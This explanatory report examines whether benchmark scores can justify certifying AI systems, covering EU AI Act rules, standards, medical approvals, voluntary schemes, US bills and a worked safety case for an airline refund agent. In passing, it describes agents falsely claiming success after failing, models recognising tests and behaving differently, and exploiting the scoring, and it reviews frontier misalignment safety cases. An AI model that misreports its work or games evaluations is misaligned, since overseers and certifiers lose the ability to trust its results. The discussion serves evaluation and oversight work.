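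Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the rule most closely related to reliability benchmarks. It requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical thresholds. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

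In the EU AI Act, robustness mainly concerns errors and faults, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to fool a model. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that both require a system to withstand disruptions to its performance, and they examine how hard this is to put into practice given current machine learning research. Deciding what level is "appropriate" is especially hard for cybersecurity, because results against known attacks are weak evidence of how a system will perform against adaptive ones.

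A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. According to SpringLex, which reproduces the original 2024 text, systems under points 2 to 8 of the annex follow a procedure based on internal control, without a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments). Under this procedure, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, the provider of the hiring program checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.

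In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is a declaration and not a certificate. Biometric systems are the main exception on the list. According to European Commission's *Article 43*, their providers can choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if they fully apply the relevant standards. Regulated products such as medical devices go through the assessment that their own product law requires. (The 2026 amendments also changed Article 43.)

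A benchmark score alone could not satisfy the Act, because the provider must also address risk management, training data, logging, transparency and human oversight. But when a provider assesses itself, no outsider has to judge whether its accuracy test was adequate before the system is sold. The hiring program's provider might choose an easy benchmark, report 95% and declare that level appropriate. An authority could object later, but by then employers would already be using the program.

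### The missing European standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to make words like "appropriate" specific. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the published standard against the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

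The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules by an amending law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which cites the late standards and delays in setting up conformity assessment in the member countries. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

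The amending law also narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency don't qualify, even inside a regulated product. The law also removed machinery from the full high-risk regime, though *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the law, notes that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

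By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as providing requirements and guidance for a provider's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. A provider that follows the standard has evidence that it organises its work properly, but still has no accepted way to show that its AI system is accurate enough.

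The standards that matter most for benchmarks, those on accuracy and robustness, started late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Yet DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

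Even a finished accuracy standard may not contain a pass mark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both hiring software and a system that controls a power grid. The standard will probably cover how providers choose and report their measures, and let them set the required level of accuracy through their own risk assessment.

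Who writes such standards is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By October, the Commission hadn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

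### Medical devices

Medical regulators give test results more weight than aviation regulators do. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main study, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of people without the disease, exceeding the researchers' preset goals of 85% and 82.5%.

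The trial closely resembles a benchmark, with reference answers and a fixed scoring method, but its data came from the kind of clinic that would use the product. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures, so the score included the effect of bad photographs. The trial was still small for its purpose. The 95% interval for the detection rate ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could have been below the 85% goal.

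The FDA also reviewed the device's design, software and labelling, so the trial result wasn't enough by itself. Many other AI devices never go through such a trial. Instead, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the American market, often by testing it on stored images. A strong result on a well-chosen set of images can be the main evidence of performance, though the maker still has to document the software and its risks.

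The FDA also lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan for updates. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each test must produce. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. The airline's rule for which changes require which tests could take the same form.

### Utah's staged approval

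Utah is trying a different approach that draws most of its evidence from supervised use. A state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

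In the first stage, the physician can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, but in the second, the patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, and after 500 the limit would be 0.6%. That may be good enough because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. It would be much too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

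The pilot avoids two weaknesses of benchmarks, since the patients are real and the physicians see the kinds of requests that actually come in. But the AI's suggestion may influence the physicians who judge it. A regulator copying the scheme should specify how many errors would stop the AI from moving to the next stage, since otherwise it could advance just by handling enough patients.

### Voluntary schemes

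AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, grades AI systems on test results alone. Its first full version, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. The official test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts, and a set of language models checks whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules.

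Most grades compare the system with a reference based on freely available open models. A system is "Very Good" if it breaks the rules less than half as often as the reference, "Good" if it does so between half and one and a half times as often, "Fair" if it does so between one and a half and three times as often, and "Poor" if it does so more than three times as often. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 1.5% is Good. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, a failure rate below 0.1%.

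So a system can earn an AILuminate grade with a benchmark score, but the grade shows very little. It covers single replies, so it wouldn't show whether the refund agent sends money to the right card. A system that refused every prompt would be graded Excellent. A system with no failures on 12,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to one in 4,000, even if those prompts were a perfect sample of what users ask.

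AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to what the airline needs because it was designed for agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. An independent auditor reviews the applicant's policies and technical controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, or misuse its tools. A certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter.

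Good test results can't earn an AIUC-1 certificate without the audit. The certificate means the certified company met the standard's requirements, but it doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate. The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. Claims cost insurers money, so it has a reason to want certified agents to be safe, but it also benefits from certifying more of them.

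Unlike AILuminate, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and an organisation can be certified without reaching any particular benchmark score. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, and a planned standard on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems themselves.

### Proposals in the United States

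The United States has no general law for certifying AI systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a licensing scheme, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety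 standards, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Test results would probably matter more under these three bills than they do in aviation, since evaluations are central to each bill. Good results still wouldn't guarantee approval, because the government could block a model it considered dangerous.

The choice of evaluator is also contested. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reports that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

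The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Without an agreed standard, two auditors could also reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

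## The case for and against certifying on benchmark results

Established certification schemes rarely approve anything on a test score alone, but most of them grew up around other technologies. Their practice doesn't settle whether a score could be enough for the refund agent. For a score to justify a certificate by itself, five things have to be true:

1. The score measures the property that the certificate is about.
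2. The test cases resemble the ones the agent will meet in use.
3. The agent behaves in use as it did in the test.
4. The agent in use is the same system that the testers ran.
5. The measured failure rate is low enough, even allowing for its uncertainty.

A certifier can't be certain of any of these. If it is 90% confident of each, and its doubts are unrelated, it should be only 59% confident that all five hold. To reach 95% overall, it needs about 99% confidence in each.

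### Where each premise can fail

A score measures the right property if a system passes a case when it behaves as the certificate describes and fails when it doesn't. This usually goes wrong when the certificate covers behavior that the benchmark doesn't score. An agent that immediately ends every conversation passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so a pass there doesn't always mean that the agent handled a request well. The certifier can narrow the certificate to what the benchmark scores, such as whether a refund goes to the card on the booking, but then the airline learns less from it.

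Drawing the cases at random from the airline's recent requests would make them resemble actual use, at least until the requests change. In the ski season example, a different mix of requests cut the success rate from 90% to 80.4% with no change in the agent. Random sampling also fails against fraudsters, who look for the requests that a sample of ordinary customers would miss.

Realistic test cases don't help if the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently, or if it passes by exploiting the scoring. An airline can hide tests of its chatbot among real conversations, but a certifier can't do the same for an AI system meant to run a power grid in an emergency, because there is no similar stream of real use to hide them in.

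Keeping the tested system in place is the easiest condition to meet because it mostly requires contracts and record-keeping. The airline can be least sure of this when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could update the model without the airline noticing.

Extra test cases reduce uncertainty about the failure rate but do little to support the other four premises. Even for the failure rate, the airline needs about 30,000 error-free payments to support its limit of one error in ten thousand. Someone also has to judge whether that limit is low enough, because test results can't settle it.

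### The crash-test objection

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, reject the whole approach. They argue that no benchmark, of any size, can currently show how a system built on deep learning will behave later. (Deep learning is the method behind current language models, in which training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data.)

Established safety tests in other fields rely on scientific theory. If a car protects its passengers in a crash test at 50 km/h, a regulator can conclude that it would also protect them at 30 km/h. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a crash with less deceleration puts less force on the car. In drug trials, pharmacological theory links a patient's weight to the right dose, so researchers know to include patients of different weights.

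Testers have no comparable theory of which features of a request affect a language model's response, and publishing the training data and the model's design wouldn't supply one. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In their six-item test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it then gives bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using the word. The dangerous requests also all contain "bomb", so a toy that refused requests containing that word would get the same score but behave differently outside the test.

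A tester who suspected that the toy had learned the "help" rule could check by asking it for help with homework, but this works only for rules that somebody thinks of. A random sample can put a limit on the failure rate without anyone having to guess the rule. If the toy's maker drew 3,000 requests at random from those of real children, and the toy handled all of them safely, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for such requests would be 0.1%.

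Stanovsky and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing to overfitting. Developers who keep changing a model until it passes end up fitting it to the quirks of the benchmark, even if the benchmark is hidden. Overfitting is a good reason to use each set of cases only once, but it isn't an objection to testing on a fresh sample.

A theory lets us draw conclusions about cases outside the sample. The car regulator can draw conclusions about speeds that nobody tested, but the 3,000 requests are weak evidence about how the toy would respond to children in another country, or to a teenager trying to make it say something vile. So I think the objection's force comes from its second and third premises, not from the counting of failures.

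Crash tests are also less reliable than the analogy suggests. Newton's law doesn't guarantee that an airbag will fire correctly in a slower crash, or that the car will do well in a side impact. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that no regulation is perfect, but reply that when cars or drugs cause harm, experts can correct the theory and the tests. Testers of AI systems learn from failures too, but without a theory they can't tell how much of what they learn applies to the next model.

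The refund agent is arguably more like a driver than a car body, and governments license drivers after a short test without any theory of how the brain works. Stanovsky and colleagues respond that the law can hold people to account, while punishment can't reform an AI system. The airline would still be liable, as Air Canada was, but only after the harm was done. Examiners also know from long experience how people who pass the test go on to drive, and nobody has that experience with a model released last month.

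They think mathematical proof offers little help. Even checking that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is an NP-complete problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But an engineer could guarantee the capital letters without proving anything about the model, by adding a few lines of ordinary code to capitalise each sentence after the model writes it. The airline's $500 block works the same way, so a certificate for the whole system can rest partly on mechanisms that engineers do understand.

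Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting AI uses into two tiers. Where a malfunction would be too serious, a person must oversee every AI suggestion, however well the model scores. Where the risk is acceptable, as in games or spam filters, the product carries a warning label. They leave the sorting to regulators but give medical devices as an example of the strict tier. That would rule out letting IDx-DR diagnose eye disease without a specialist, despite its trial results. They also warn that the human overseer may become a "rubber stamp".

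### Scores as minimum requirements

A middle position uses benchmark scores only to set minimum requirements. Rabanser and colleagues advise people choosing an agent to examine the metrics that matter for their application, not just the overall score. They also treat their safety metrics as hard constraints, so good results elsewhere can't offset a poor safety result.

Setting a minimum score for each dimension of reliability can catch a weakness that an average would hide. An agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for predictability and 0.50 for robustness averages 0.80, the same as an agent that scores 0.80 on all three. A minimum of 0.75 on each would reject the first agent and pass the second. Passing wouldn't be enough for approval, however, because the Princeton framework leaves out deliberate attacks. An agent could meet every minimum and still be tricked into paying a fraudster.

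Minimums work better for refusing a system than for approving one. Suppose the refund agent sends one payment out of 50 to the wrong card. If the agent met the limit of one such error in 10,000 payments, the chance of seeing any in 50 would be only 0.5%, so the airline has strong grounds to refuse it. If all 50 payments are correct, the airline has learned very little, because an agent with 100 times the permitted error rate would pass 61% of the time. Approval also requires all five premises to hold, and one well-documented failure can be enough to rule it out.

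Refusing certification because of a benchmark failure still depends on some of the premises. The failure has to be the agent's and not the result of a faulty task, and nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks contained errors. The failure also has to be relevant to how the agent will be used. Suppose all 50 test cases were two-card bookings, which make up one request in a hundred. An agent exactly at the limit could misdirect one in a hundred of these bookings, and it would then have a 39% chance of making at least one error in the test. A certifier that refused agents for a single error would often refuse an acceptable one.

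A developer who is refused certification can also fix the failed cases and apply again. If the certifier reuses the test, each attempt makes a pass less informative. Using fresh cases and limiting the number of attempts would slow this loss of information.

### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case uses the benchmark score as evidence within a larger argument. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the evidence, the step from the smaller claims to the main claim, and the choice of main claim.

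For the refund agent, the claim might be that one fixed version can run for six months and issue refunds of up to $500 without a person approving each one. Under the same claim, no more than one payment in ten thousand would go to the wrong person, and wrong refunds would never cost more than $80,000 in a day.

| What has to be true | What the benchmark contributes | What else the airline needs | Remaining doubt |
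|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the right person | 50 correct payments rule out only error rates above about 6% | Software that refunds only the card on the booking, with two-card bookings going to staff | The booking may list the wrong card |
| Daily losses stay under $80,000 | Nothing | Software limits on each refund and on the day's total | Someone may set the limits wrongly |
| Most decisions are correct | 45 of 50, so roughly 79% to 96% | Staff review of 50 cases a day | The mix of requests may change |
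| Fraud doesn't pay | Nothing without a separate attack test | Refunds never above the price paid, and a check that the passenger didn't fly | New kinds of attack |
| Staff notice failures and can stop the agent | Nothing | Monitoring, a stop control and practice in using it | Reviewers may approve everything |
| The system stays the same | A result for one version only | A contract against silent updates, and a rule for retesting | Small changes may have wide effects |

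The daily limit matters because the $500 block protects only against large single errors. An agent that suddenly approved all thousand requests at $500 each would cost $500,000 in a day. If ordinary refunds come to about $60,000 a day, the software can pause the agent at $80,000 without interrupting normal business. Small daily losses would stay under that limit, so the airline also needs the daily review.

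Reviewers need testing as well. The airline could plant ten known mistakes among each week's cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only five, the true number of mistakes is probably about twice what the reviews show.

The benchmark is still useful here because it shows that failures will be common. Advani also found that agents often claim success after failing. Together, these findings are a reason to have the payment software send the confirmation, so that customers don't have to rely on the agent's report.

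This safety case is also incomplete because it covers money but not personal data. The agent could reveal another passenger's travel plans without transferring any money. A reviewer could accept the claim about refunds but should reject any broader claim that the agent is safe.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to write arguments of this kind about much larger risks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

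METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. A certifier in the same position would have to withhold the certificate from a system it believed to be safe, because its job is to decide whether the evidence demonstrates the claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a full safety case. It divides the argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the models the report covers, and tests of their alignment.

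Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence alone, so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That works only if the lines of evidence don't share a weakness. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, this would undermine the alignment tests and the record of earlier models, to the extent that the record came from similar tests.

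In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument that depends on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic can't simply reuse it for later models.

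Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had more access for its next assessment, a November 2026 review of the same report's section on automated R&D, but could publish less of what it found. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, so they could no longer measure how far the models were from the danger level.

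In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the argument.

Safeguards need evidence just as models do. According to the same security blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are filters against misuse. An airline could likewise list its $500 block in a safety case without knowing that someone had switched it off.

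OpenAI began moving towards safety cases in September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to OpenAI's process, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

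A developer that writes and approves its own safety case is declaring its system safe without independent certification. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial step towards independence. Four outside organisations, including METR, will work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

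### Waiting too long and approving too soon

Demanding strong evidence can also do harm, depending on what is used in the meantime. Suppose the airline's clerks send one payment in 2,000 to the wrong person and the agent would do so once in 5,000. The agent exceeds the airline's limit of one in 10,000, but at 1,000 payments a day, keeping the clerks would misdirect about 30 more payments every 100 days. Requiring the agent to beat the clerks would also be easier to test, since about 6,000 payments without an error would rule out an error rate as high as the clerks'.

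Waiting for such evidence can do much more harm than some misdirected refunds. A regulator that had demanded 275 million miles without a death before letting Waymo carry passengers would still be waiting, and by the company's own estimate there would have been 55 more serious crashes in the meantime.

False assurance is harmful because people act on it. Once the agent has a certificate, the airline may stop reviewing its work, and errors that a clerk would have caught reach customers. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, as a case in which advance regulation failed without adequate scientific testing. With AI, one missed fault can also affect a hundred airlines in the same week if they all use the same certified model, while clerks at different airlines mostly make unrelated mistakes.

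The airline can weigh the two costs. If an acceptable agent saves b dollars a day, an unacceptable one loses L, and P is the airline's confidence that the agent is acceptable, it should approve when

P × b > (1 − P) × L, or P > L / (b + L)

With savings of $2,000 a day and possible losses of $38,000, the airline needs to be more than 95% confident. If limits on the agent's permissions reduce the possible loss to $2,000, the threshold falls to 50%. A test result that is too weak to justify unrestricted use could therefore still justify a restricted trial, during which the airline would collect better evidence.

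This reasoning works for refunds because the airline can repay a customer and stop the agent after the first few errors. Where the first error could kill someone, monitoring might reveal the problem only after a death, so most of the evidence has to exist before release.
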